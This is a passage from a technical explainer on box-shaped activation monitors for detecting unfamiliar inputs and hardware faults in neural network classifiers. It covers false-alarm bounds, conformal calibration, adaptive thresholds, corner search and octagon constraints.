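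The number 2d is also the VC dimension of boxes in d dimensions. The VC dimension of a family of shapes is the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, a textbook chapter by Kearns and Vazirani, shows four points in the plane for which rectangles can do this. Five points are too many, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of them must also contain the fifth. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in 1989 that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning a family of shapes from examples, whatever their distribution. Boxes meet this condition, but each watched neuron adds two to their VC dimension and so increases the amount of data required.

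### Clusters and the traffic signs

Clustering makes the shortage of data worse. If the builder divides a class into k clusters, each with its own box, each cluster has 2d extremes and the class has up to 2dk. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate becomes 2dk/(m + 1), which is k times higher, even if the clusters differ in size. The actual increase is somewhat smaller when the boxes overlap, since a vector that leaves one box may land in another box of the same class.

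For example, the German traffic sign dataset has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, or about 912 per class, and the watched layer has 84 neurons. The limit is 18% with one box per class and 55% with three.

Henzinger and colleagues changed two settings for this dataset because the boxes had not converged sufficiently. They used fewer clusters by stopping once the relative improvement in fit fell below 0.3, instead of the 0.07 used for the other three datasets. They also enlarged the boxes by 10%. The counting argument supports both changes, since fewer clusters leave more data for each box and enlargement compensates for extreme values that have not yet appeared in the data.

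The effect of a margin depends on how a neuron's values are distributed near their extremes, so a 10% margin does not remove the same share of false alarms for every neuron. If a neuron's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its recorded maximum after 912 inputs is typically about 0.001 below the true limit. Moving the bound out by 10% of the half-width, or 0.05, then removes practically every false alarm. If the values instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the same proportional margin removes only about 30% of the alarms at the upper bound. A builder who wants a particular false-alarm rate has to measure how far normal inputs fall outside the box.

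### Outliers and trimming

More data reduces false alarms but also brings in more bad samples, and a single bad sample can make an interval far too wide. Suppose a neuron's value lies between 0 and 1 on 1,000 normal images, and one corrupted image pushes it to 5. The interval becomes [0, 5]. A new input with the value 3 would have had an enlargement score of 4 under the original interval, but it lies well inside the new one.

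An obvious defence is to ignore the most extreme values of each neuron. The builder might set the bounds so that 0.1% of the normal values lie beyond each end. That sounds harmless, but each neuron now rejects 0.2% of normal inputs, and with 1,000 independent neurons the whole box rejects

1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86%.

To limit the false-alarm rate for the whole box to 1%, the builder could leave out at most 0.0005% of the values at each end, or one in 200,000. With fewer than 200,000 inputs, the builder could not discard even one outlier per bound.

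Deciding separately for each neuron what counts as rare causes too many false alarms, because when there are thousands of neurons, few inputs are ordinary on every one. The builder needs to decide how many inputs the monitor may reject, and can do so using the enlargement score, which reduces each input to one number.

### Calibrating the enlargement score

The builder fits the boxes to one part of the data and sets aside a second part, which contains only normal inputs that the network classifies correctly. Suppose the second part has 999 inputs. The builder computes the enlargement score of each one and takes the 990th smallest score as the threshold. The monitor warns only when a new input's score is above this threshold.

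The argument is the same as for a single neuron. If the new input is exchangeable with the 999 held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. In general, split conformal prediction sets the threshold for a target rate α at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of n held-out scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026) uses this method to put error bars on a fast approximation of a plasma-physics calculation, and notes that a 10% rate requires at least nine held-out cases. By the same formula, a 1% rate requires at least 99.

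The rule does not involve the number of neurons. Calibration needs only 99 inputs for a 1% limit, whereas the widest box in the table needed 819,199. Calibration also makes trimming safe, because the builder can trim each neuron's values as before, so that no outlier determines the shape of the box, and then use the calibrated threshold to enlarge the whole box until it accepts 99% of normal inputs. A few outliers among the held-out inputs have little effect on the threshold, because the 990th score stays much the same even if one of the nine above it is enormous.

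The ranking argument also applies to the 9% enlargement in the digit experiment, which had roughly 5,000 correctly classified test images. If a new image is exchangeable with them, the probability that its score will exceed their largest is about 1 in 5,000.

With one threshold for all classes, the false-alarm rate can differ widely between classes. An overall rate of 1% can mean almost no false alarms on common traffic signs and many on a rare one. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* avoids a similar imbalance by calibrating separately within ranges of the predicted value. A monitor can likewise be calibrated separately for each predicted class, but holding out 99 images for each of the 43 traffic signs would remove 4,257 images, or 11% of the training set, from the data used to fit the boxes.

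Calibration, like the first formula, controls the average false-alarm rate. With 999 held-out inputs and the 990th score as the threshold, nearly half of calibrated monitors have a true rate slightly above 1%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an algorithm by Tong and colleagues that picks a stricter position in the sorted list, so that the error stays below the target with high probability. For the box monitor at 95% confidence, this means using the 995th score instead of the 990th. The method needs at least 299 held-out inputs, far fewer than the 9.8 million that the strip argument requires for 4,096 neurons.

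### The cost in misses

A calibrated threshold reduces false alarms by accepting more inputs of every kind. Half the normal inputs may fall outside the widest box in the table. The threshold then has to rise until 99% of normal inputs pass, and any unfamiliar input that scores below it passes too.

The score depends on the neuron that strays furthest outside its recorded range, so the neurons with the longest tails determine the threshold. If a handful of neurons regularly go 50% beyond their recorded ranges on normal inputs, the threshold settles near 0.5, which in effect widens all 4,096 intervals by half. Steady neurons then become much less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Dropping the erratic neurons, or giving them wider intervals before calibration, limits this loss of sensitivity.

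Calibrating on normal data cannot determine how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor will miss. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes this point about its robot failure detector. The detector's guarantee covers only false alarms, and guaranteeing detection would require either recorded failures or assumptions about what unfamiliar situations look like. The study limits false alarms because a system that raises them often is impractical, and measures detection by experiment.

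### When the inputs are not exchangeable

The 1% limit holds only while new inputs resemble the held-out inputs as closely as the held-out inputs resemble each other. Successive camera frames violate this condition. A car that records 25 frames per second collects 999 frames in 40 seconds, all showing nearly the same street in the same light. These frames provide little information about the scores on another road at night.

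Each step a robot takes depends on the steps before it, so *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates on whole trajectories instead of single moments. For a car, the equivalent would be to treat each drive as one sample and record its highest score. The false-alarm rate is then the share of drives with at least one false alarm, and a 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration drives.

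Conditions may also change after calibration, for instance when the system takes on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) monitors robots on new tasks, using a threshold calibrated on successful runs of familiar ones. According to the paper, exchangeability holds only approximately in this setting, because data from the new tasks do not exist when the builder sets the threshold. A new camera or a noisier sensor can have a similar effect, because small changes in the input can push a neuron across its bound.

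If the builder knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, weighting the held-out scores accordingly restores the guarantee. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* warns that this fails where there are no comparable held-out cases, and that the method then returns an infinitely wide error bar. For a prediction, this correctly shows that the data don't support a bound on the error, but a monitor with an infinite threshold never warns about the inputs for which it has no comparable held-out cases.

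Another option is to assume a limit on how far the distribution can shift and calibrate for the worst case within that limit. This requires a larger calibration set as the permitted shift grows. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares this approach with alternatives, including adaptive methods, which can handle any shift by adjusting as they run but give a slightly weaker guarantee.

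Adapting a monitor's threshold without labels has a serious weakness. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a threshold that rises a little after every warning and falls slightly after every input without one. With suitable step sizes, the long-run share of inputs that trigger a warning stays at the target, say 1%, even if a fault affects every input.

Suppose the threshold rises by about 0.05 after each warning, and a fault suddenly adds 0.5 to every score. The fault produces about ten extra warnings, which raise the threshold by 0.5, and the warning rate then returns to 1% while the fault continues. A fault that adds 0.0001 to the score with each input raises the warning rate only from 1% to 1.2%, although it has added 1 to the score after 10,000 inputs. Atarmla also proves that any monitor that has to tolerate harmless drift up to a certain speed cannot reliably detect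 a fault that develops at up to twice that speed, however large the fault becomes.

### Adapting with labels from operation

Labels can separate the two cases because they show whether a warning was false. The extended version of *Into the Unknown* (2023), with Konstantin Kueffner as first author, describes a monitor that collects labels while it runs. Every input that triggers a warning goes to a person, who supplies the correct class. Inputs the network misclassified are saved for retraining, while a warning on a correctly classified input is false and counts against the monitor.

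When the share of correct warnings falls below a target, which they set at 90%, the monitor updates the centres of its clusters and raises the threshold for the class concerned. Let t be the old threshold and s the score of the falsely rejected input. The new threshold is

t + (s − t) × (N₀/N),

where N is the number of labelled samples of that class collected so far, and N₀ is 5% of the average class size in the original data. For a class of average size the fraction starts at 0.05, so a false warning with a score of 1.4 raises a threshold of 1 to only 1.02. The small fraction prevents one outlier from stretching the accepted region as it would stretch a fitted box.

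The monitor also applies principal component analysis to the activations, which replaces the neurons with fewer combined coordinates and so leaves fewer ranges for a normal input to violate. On the handwritten digits, both the transformation and the moving threshold raised the share of correct warnings.

When the collection contains enough images of an unknown class, the method retrains a copy of the network to recognise that class and builds a new monitor. The experiments capped labels at 5% of each dataset, or 10% for a collection of handwritten letters and digits with 47 classes. On four of the five datasets, the adjustable monitor requested labels least often, and it requested them less often as it adapted.

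The traffic signs were again the exception. A simple check of the network's own confidence did best on them, with 75% of its warnings correct. Lukina and colleagues explain that unfamiliar signs can lie very close to familiar ones once the monitor has learned most of the classes. A better threshold cannot separate inputs with nearly the same scores.

They therefore also tried retraining the network with a penalty for inputs whose activations lie far from the centre of their cluster. This packs each known class more tightly and leaves more room outside the boxes. On the traffic signs, the share of correct warnings stayed at 67%, but the system learned 42 of the 43 classes instead of 37. In separate tests, most of the improvement came from detecting more unfamiliar inputs. False alarms decreased on the handwritten digits but sometimes increased on other datasets.

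If a person labels only the inputs that trigger warnings, the labels show how many warnings were false but not how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor accepted. The threshold can therefore rise in response to false warnings but not fall in response to such misses, and it returns to its starting value only when retraining produces a new monitor. Having the person also label a small random sample of accepted inputs would provide an estimate of the number of misses, but some of the labelling effort would go to inputs that are mostly normal.

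## Finding what the box wrongly accepts

Calibration sets how often the monitor warns about normal inputs, but how often it misses unfamiliar ones depends on what else lies inside the box. A builder cannot list every unfamiliar input in advance, but can search the box for regions that contain none of the recorded vectors.

### Why a box is mostly empty

A fitted box does not capture how neurons vary together, and even a loose dependence between two neurons can leave most of the box empty. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1 on the recorded inputs. Their activation vectors then lie in a band along the diagonal that covers only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the box.

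The empty share of the box grows quickly with the number of neurons. If 40 neurons form 20 such pairs, the recorded vectors can occupy at most 0.19²⁰ of the box's volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁵.

A box can also be nearly empty when no two neurons are correlated. Suppose the normal vectors fill a ball of radius 1, and the builder has enough data for the box to converge. Every neuron then ranges from −1 to 1, so the box is a cube that touches the ball on all sides. For an even number of neurons d, the ball fills this share of the cube:

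π^(d/2) / (2^d × (d/2)!).

The ball fills 79% of the cube for two neurons, 0.25% for 10 and about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of it for 40. A vector is in the ball only if its squared values add up to no more than 1. A value picked at random between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the squares of 40 such values add up to about 13. Almost every point in the cube is therefore far outside the ball, although each of its 40 values is ordinary on its own.

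### Searching the corners

The points of a box furthest from its centre are its corners, where every neuron is at one end of its range. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, developed a method for finding corners that are far from all the training data. They treat a corner as a small region instead of a single point. Each neuron's range has a narrow strip at each end, and a vector lies in a corner if each value falls in one of that neuron's strips.

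Each neuron's interval has two ends, so a box over d neurons has 2^d corners, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 neurons. Each image produces one vector, which can lie in at most one corner, so the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits can occupy at most about 5 corners in every 100 million.

An empty corner is weak evidence of a gap in the data. Suppose the vectors were spread evenly through the whole box and each strip took up a tenth of its neuron's range. The probability of a vector landing in any of the corners would be 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, so practically every corner would be empty even though the data had no gaps. Cheng and colleagues therefore also check how far a corner is from the nearest training vector.

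To measure this, they turn each vector into a string of bits, with three bits per neuron. A value in the bottom strip becomes 000 and a value in the top strip becomes 111. They divide the stretch between the strips into two equal bands, coded 001 and 011. Neighbouring bands differ by one bit, so the Hamming distance between two strings (the number of bits that differ) is the number of bands between the two vectors' values, summed over all neurons.

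The box for class A in the toy network shows how this works. Its ranges are 0.30 to 0.52 for n₁ and 0.45 to 0.51 for n₂. If the strips are 0.02 wide for n₁ and 0.01 wide for n₂, the four recorded vectors get these codes:

| Activation vector (n₁, n₂) | Code |
|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.45) | 000 000 |
| (0.38, 0.51) | 001 111 |
| (0.40, 0.48) | 001 011 |
| (0.52, 0.48) | 111 011 |

The four corners have the codes 000 000, 000 111, 111 000 and 111 111. Corner 000 000 contains a recorded vector. Corners 000 111 and 111 111 are each one bit away from a recorded vector, while 111 000 is two bits away from the nearest one. If the builder discards every corner within one bit of the data, only 111 000 remains. The monitor accepted the input (0.15, 0.68) from the earlier example, which falls in this corner.

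The result depends partly on where the boundaries between bands are. The value 0.48 lies exactly on a boundary, and the rule assigns it to the upper band. If that boundary were slightly higher, the last vector's code would be 111 001, and the filter would also discard the corner 111 000.

Listing a trillion corners is impractical, so Cheng and colleagues store sets of strings in binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no questions about successive bits. Strings that continue the same way share the later questions. With three bits per neuron, five questions per neuron are enough to describe all the corners, so 200 questions cover the 1.1 trillion corners of a 40-neuron box.

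The search takes three steps:

1. Store the codes of all the training vectors in one diagram and the codes of all the corners in another.
2. Subtract the training codes from the corners, which leaves the unsupported corners.
3. Enlarge the set of training codes by adding every string that differs from one of them in a single bit, repeat this until the set reaches the chosen distance, and subtract the result too.

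If the monitor has several boxes, a corner of one box may lie well inside another, and the method discards such corners.

In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues examined corners more than three bits from every training vector. With 40 neurons, this requirement excludes few corners. Even with the coarsest coding, which uses two bits per neuron, at most 80 corners lie within three bits of any one training vector. All 60,000 images together therefore rule out fewer than 5 million of the 1.1 trillion corners, leaving far more than anyone can test. Requiring a larger distance would leave fewer corners, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that future work could rank corners by estimated probability instead.

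### What the network predicts in the corners

Cheng and colleagues tested two networks, one for handwritten digits with 40 watched neurons and one for German traffic signs with 84. For each network, they took 1,000 unsupported corners and picked 10 random points in each. They fed these 10,000 artificial vectors directly into the layers after the watched one, as if an image had produced them.

On the digits, the network assigned a high probability to a single class for samples from many corners. The box would have accepted all these samples, so neither the monitor nor the network's confidence would have revealed a problem.

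To fix this, they retrained the network to be unsure in the corners. They froze the layers up to the watched one, because changing them would have altered the activation vectors and made the box invalid. They trained the remaining layers on the original vectors with their correct labels, and on the corner vectors with a target probability of 1/10 for every digit.

After the retraining, the network gave every class a probability of about 0.1 on the corner samples. Its accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and rose from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images. A nearly uniform prediction can now serve as a second warning sign when the box has accepted an input. However, the experiment covered only 1,000 of more than a trillion corners, so it does not establish how the network behaves in the others or in the empty space between them.

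### Whether real inputs reach the empty regions

An empty corner of the box matters only if some input can reach it, and the corner's volume does not measure how likely that is. A network computes all its neurons from the same image, which may make many combinations of values impossible. For example, two neurons with identical weights have the same value on every input. The box contains vectors in which their values differ, but accepting these vectors does no harm because no image can produce them.

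Cheng and colleagues tried to create images that land in chosen corners. They first looked for the parts of an image that drive each neuron to its highest or lowest value, hoping to combine them into a new image. For each neuron, they took the five images with the highest values and the five with the lowest, and traced those values back to regions of the image with layer-wise relevance propagation. This did not give them usable parts. On a 20 km/h sign, for instance, the area responsible for a neuron's highest values overlapped considerably with the area responsible for its lowest.

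Their second approach started from a training image and changed its pixels little by little to reduce the quantity

(distance from the corner) − λ × (classification error).

The distance is between the image's activation vector and a point in the chosen corner. The second term rewards changes that make the network give a wrong answer, and λ sets the weight of this term. The method produced images whose activation vectors fell inside chosen corners. One began as a handwritten 1 that the network classified correctly and ended as an image it classified as a 4.

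When the strips were narrow, it was often difficult for the method to reach a given corner. Cheng and colleagues note that this does not prove the corner unreachable, and that only formal verification could determine whether it can be reached.

These results show that someone can reach some corners of the box by deliberately altering an image, but not how often a camera would produce such an image by accident, because a search that adjusts pixels towards a target does not measure how common the result is. The case against the box therefore needs more than the argument from volume. It also needs examples of plausible changes to the input that leave the activation vector inside the box.

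### Changes spread across many neurons

A box can fail to detect a large change if the change is spread across many neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,024 independent neurons whose normal values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the builder fits a box to 10,000 normal vectors. A new condition shifts the activation vector by a total of 10 standard deviations.

If the whole shift falls on one neuron, the monitor almost certainly warns, because the box extends only about 3.9 standard deviations to each side. If the shift is spread evenly, each neuron moves by only 10/√1024, or about 0.31 standard deviations. The box already raises false alarms on about 19% of normal inputs. It warns on roughly 30% of the shifted inputs, and most of those warnings would have occurred without the shift.

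Adding up the neurons makes the change obvious. Consider the projection of the vector onto the direction of the shift, which is the sum of all the values divided by 32:

z = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₂₄) / 32.

On normal inputs, z has a standard deviation of 1. The shift adds 0.31/32 to z through each of the 1,024 neurons, or about 10 in total. A detector that used only z would catch nearly every shifted input with very few false alarms.

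That comparison favors the projection, since a builder seldom knows the direction of a shift beforehand. The vector's squared length, v₁² + … + v₁₀₂₄², can be used without knowing the direction. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, it would catch about 43% of the shifted inputs. A box widened to the same false-alarm rate would flag only 2% of them, because the enlargement score depends on the most extreme neuron, and a shift of 0.31 rarely changes that score much.

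### Inputs that activate the network weakly

With ReLU neurons, the box may also raise no warning for an input that activates the network only weakly. If every neuron was zero on at least one recorded input, all the lower bounds are zero and the box accepts a vector of all zeros, even if no recorded input switched off all the neurons together. It also accepts any recorded vector multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, since each value moves towards zero and stays within its range.

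Using a separate box for each class offers some protection against accepting the all-zero vector. In the toy network, the box for class A requires n₁ to be at least 0.30, and the box for class B requires n₂ to be at least 0.27, so both reject it. A box rejects the all-zero vector if at least one neuron was active for every input used to build the box, which is less likely when the box covers many classes.

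Several studies have found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weak activations. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs. The signals in the later layers shrank as the images departed further from the training data. *T2FNorm* (2023) reports an average vector length of 0.15 for unfamiliar images, against 0.9 to 1 for familiar ones. That network was specially trained in a way that encourages such a gap, so the size of the difference may not be typical.

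Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to training, which makes each layer's weights respond strongly to the few directions in which training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it. Eventually the constants built into the layers dominate, and the network's output drifts towards the prediction it would make without seeing any input. The researchers observed this drift across eight datasets of images and text, but also found exceptions, such as images altered to mislead the network.

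Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise found that the activation vectors of unfamiliar inputs gather around one point. They detect these inputs by how close their vectors are to that point. If the point lies inside the box, a box monitor will accept many of them.

Other networks behave in the opposite way. *ReAct* (2021) found abnormally high activations on unfamiliar images and traced them largely to batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using averages from the training data. Those averages are wrong for unfamiliar images, and *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) describes how the mismatch can push neurons far above their usual values, which a box is well suited to detect. Batch normalisation is probably not the only cause, because *ReAct* also found unusual activation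 patterns in a network trained without it.

The broadest evidence comes from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which tested 44 image networks. It studies a different detector, which measures how far a vector is from the nearest class average, scaled by the usual variation in each direction. The paper rejects the general claim that unfamiliar images produce shorter vectors. But in one network, SwinV2, many unfamiliar images did have short vectors, and the detector systematically accepted them. Artificially lengthening the vectors of unfamiliar images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

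This detector could wrongly accept even very simple images, because a black or single-coloured picture varies so little that it often produces only small activations. Of 17 collections of synthetic images, the detector failed on 10 with SwinV2 and on 14 with another network, where failing meant accepting at least 10% of a collection's images. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before measuring the distance removed all these failures.

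None of these studies tested a box, and a box around ReLU neurons differs from the detector that Müller and Hein examined. But a builder can easily check for the risk by feeding the monitor black images, blank images and faded copies of normal images, and seeing whether it raises a warning. If it does not, one possible repair is to record the range of the activation vector's length as well, and check new inputs against it. This adds only one check, and it catches vectors that are unusually short as well as many that are unusually long.

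### Hardware faults

Intervals are much better at catching errors that drive individual neurons to extreme values. Bits in computer memory occasionally flip, for example when a particle produced by cosmic radiation strikes a chip. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, switching the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero and have a 0 in that position, so a single flip can make a tiny weight enormous.

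*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduces Ranger, a tool for containing such errors. Ranger records the range of values in each activation layer on a sample of the training data. If a value later exceeds the upper bound, Ranger replaces it with the bound and lets the calculation continue. It applies the same bounds to some of the operations that follow, such as pooling, which takes the maximum or average of each small area and so cannot normally produce a value larger than its largest input.

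The method relies on the fact that most of a network's operations turn larger input errors into larger output errors. A fault that badly distorts the network's final output therefore usually causes a large deviation where it starts. Reducing that deviation to the normal range leaves a small error, which the network can often tolerate. In one example, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°.

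Chen and colleagues injected thousands of random bit flips into eight networks. Without protection, 14.92% of the flips changed the answer of the six classifiers, and with Ranger only 0.44% did. For steering, one network's error rate fell from 24.98% to 0.49%, but another's fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%, because its final step converted small errors into large changes of angle. Ranger increased computation by about 0.5% on average and did not reduce the accuracy of any network.

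It also rarely interfered with normal inputs. On a network called VGG16, values exceeded their bounds in only 5 of 50,000 cases with unseen images and no faults. The ranking argument explains why. Ranger keeps one range for a whole layer instead of one for each neuron, so VGG16 needs only 13 upper bounds, and Chen and colleagues fitted them to 186,056 images. The expected number of violations among 50,000 similar images is at most

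50,000 × 13/186,057 ≈ 3.5,

which is close to the 5 that they observed. A shared range would be too loose to catch most unfamiliar images, because a neuron that normally stays below 1 could rise to the highest value of any neuron in its layer. A value of 10³⁶ is out of range either way.

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) measured how well such ranges detect faults. They flipped bits in the stored weights or in the neurons' values, and counted a warning as correct if the fault had changed a right answer into a wrong one. Recall is the share of these harmful faults that triggered a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that were correct.

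| Network | Weight faults: precision | Weight faults: recall | Neuron faults: precision | Neuron faults: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 82.0% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 98.9% | 91.3% | 99.4% |

The lower precision for neuron faults is less troubling than it looks. Geissler and colleagues had checked that the ranges produced no warnings on the test images when there was no fault, so even the incorrect warnings were caused by real faults that did not change the answer.

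Almost none of the faults that stayed within range changed an answer. Flips in the lower bits, which alter a number only slightly, never did in these tests. A range check can therefore miss many bit flips without much harm, because the size of the deviation is a good guide to the damage. It is not a reliable guide for unfamiliar inputs, because the network can be confidently wrong even when every activation is within its range.

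## Tightening the monitor with more boxes or with relations between neurons

A single box accepts too many activation vectors because it covers the gaps between groups of recorded vectors and does not capture how neurons vary together. A builder can exclude the gaps by fitting several smaller boxes, and can capture the dependence by adding constraints that link neurons. With either change, the monitor usually catches more unfamiliar inputs and raises more false alarms. The computing resources they need grow at very different rates as the watched layer gets wider.

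### Choosing the number of boxes

Henzinger and colleagues decide when to stop adding k-means clusters by looking at the inertia, which is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors and the centres of their clusters. If Iₖ is the inertia with k clusters, the builder stops at k when

1 − Iₖ₊₁/Iₖ < τ,

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A low τ produces many small boxes, and a high τ produces a few large ones.

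Wu and colleagues use a small example with five vectors:

| | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Vector 3 | Vector 4 | Vector 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The best possible groupings of these vectors have the following inertias:

| Clusters | Inertia | Improvement from adding another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.072 | 80% |
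| 2 | 0.218 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.110 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | – |

With τ = 0.6, the builder stops at two clusters, one with the first three vectors and one with the last two. With τ = 0.07, the value that Henzinger and colleagues used for three of their datasets, it continues until every vector has its own cluster. A box around a single vector has zero width for every neuron, so it accepts only an exact copy of that vector. Thousands of vectors would not normally all split into single-vector clusters at τ = 0.07, but some clusters can still become too small to be useful.

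### Measuring how much space the boxes cover

Wu and colleagues compare values of τ by measuring how much of the original box the smaller boxes still cover. They divide each neuron's range into as many equal parts as there are vectors, which cuts the original box into cells. The clustering coverage is the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch.

In the example, the original box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. Five parts per neuron give 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The formula printed in the paper subtracts two terms in the wrong order, but the cells are easy to count directly:

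- The box around the first three vectors is [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0]. It stays within the first column, which ends at 0.28, and reaches from the second row to the fifth, so it touches 4 cells.
- The box around the other two is [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. It reaches from the third column to the fifth and stays within the first row, so it touches 3 cells.

The coverage is therefore 7/25, or 0.28. This is higher than the 12.5% of the original area that the two boxes fill, because the method counts a whole cell even if a box touches only part of it.

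When boxes overlap, adding up their cells counts some cells twice. Wu and colleagues treat this sum as an upper limit and subtract the overlap of every pair of boxes to get a lower limit. In their experiments, the two limits differed by less than one part in a thousand. They also found that coverage hardly changes when τ is close to 0 or 1, so they use binary search to find the range in between where τ affects coverage.

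Coverage becomes harder to interpret as neurons are added. If two boxes over 40 neurons each span 80% of every neuron's original range, together they cover at most 2 × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.03%, of the original box's volume. That looks like a very tight fit, although each interval is only a fifth narrower than the original. Coverage is therefore useful for comparing values of τ on the same layer, but not for comparing layers of different widths.

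### Results on digits and clothing

Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a handwritten-digit network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested them on 10,000 new digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the unfamiliar images.

Lowering τ could greatly reduce the misses. In most cases, the number of correctly accepted digits fell only when τ was below about 0.1, which suggests that the boxes had been too coarse at higher values. The effect varied between classes, and changing τ made no difference for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9.

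Wu and colleagues recommend choosing τ separately for each class and layer, and report that this always allowed a better balance of correct warnings and misses than a single τ for all classes. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the separate choices include using the same τ everywhere. A fair comparison would choose τ on one set of images and measure the result on another.

### Boxes for known mistakes

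The extra boxes that Wu and colleagues fit to misclassified inputs only change some acceptances to "uncertain". They never cause a rejection, because the monitor already rejects any vector outside the boxes for correct answers.

The verdict can reveal that a box is too large. In another of their examples, a network assigns six inputs to class 1, but two of them belong to class 2:

| True class | First neuron | Second neuron |
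|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.381 |

One box around the four correct vectors would also contain both mistakes, so the monitor would return "uncertain" for them. With one box around the first two correct vectors and another around the last two, both mistakes would lie between the boxes, and the monitor would reject them.

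On the digits, most monitors either never returned uncertain verdicts or stopped returning them when τ was small. Wu and colleagues warn that the absence of uncertain verdicts can be misleading, because clusters with only one vector also remove the overlap. If lowering τ further catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more normal ones, they suggest checking whether a box is the wrong shape or whether the network mixes the two kinds of input.

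An accurate network also makes few mistakes to learn from. This one classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, so it made about 144 mistakes, an average of 14 per digit. A box fitted to 14 vectors is likely to leave out many future mistakes, especially in a wide layer.

### Where clustering runs out

Clustering can approximate a relation between neurons, but the number of boxes grows quickly. If two neurons always take equal values between 0 and 1, one box covers the whole unit square. Using k equal boxes along the diagonal reduces the covered area to 1/k, so ten boxes remove 90% of the excess area.

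Suppose a layer has 40 neurons in 20 such pairs, and the pairs vary independently. To halve the excess area for every pair, the builder needs a box for each combination of halves, which means 2²⁰, or about a million boxes. A class of handwritten digits has only about 6,000 training images to divide among those boxes. A single constraint per pair, on the difference between its two neurons' values, removes the excess completely.

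### Octagons

Miné, in *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices*, describes a method that limits each variable and the difference between every two variables. An octagon also limits their sums. For every pair of neurons i and j, it sets a lower and an upper bound on

vᵢ − vⱼ  and  vᵢ + vⱼ.

For two neurons, limits on their difference and sum cut the corners off a rectangle and leave a shape with up to eight sides, which is why it is called an octagon. The builder fits an octagon by recording the lowest and highest values of each neuron and of the difference and sum of each pair.

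In class A of the toy network, n₁ − n₂ ranges from −0.15 to 0.04 over the four recorded vectors, and n₁ + n₂ ranges from 0.75 to 1.00. The vector in the unsupported corner, (0.514, 0.453), has a difference of 0.061, so the octagon rejects it. But the octagon also rejects (0.50, 0.51), whose sum is 1.01, even though the box accepted it. If that vector comes from a normal input, the octagon has added a false alarm.

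An octagon over d neurons has 2d² bounds, compared with 2d for a box. The octagon has 3,200 bounds for 40 neurons and 33.6 million for 4,096. Checking a new vector against the octagon takes a similar number of steps.

Each bound is another extreme that a new normal vector might exceed, so by the ranking argument, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 2d/(m + 1) to 2d²/(m + 1). For 40 neurons and 6,000 recorded images, it rises from 1.3% to 53%. The actual rate is often lower, because one vector can set many of the extremes, but the builder can no longer count on a low rate without calibration.

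Octagons also miss relations that involve more than two neurons. Suppose the normal vectors again fill a ball of radius 1 in 40 dimensions. In the tightest octagon, the sum or difference of any two values can reach √2, so the octagon contains the vector whose 40 values are all 0.707. That vector is about 4.5 from the centre, far outside the ball. The octagon does exclude the corners of the box, which are about 6.3 from the centre.

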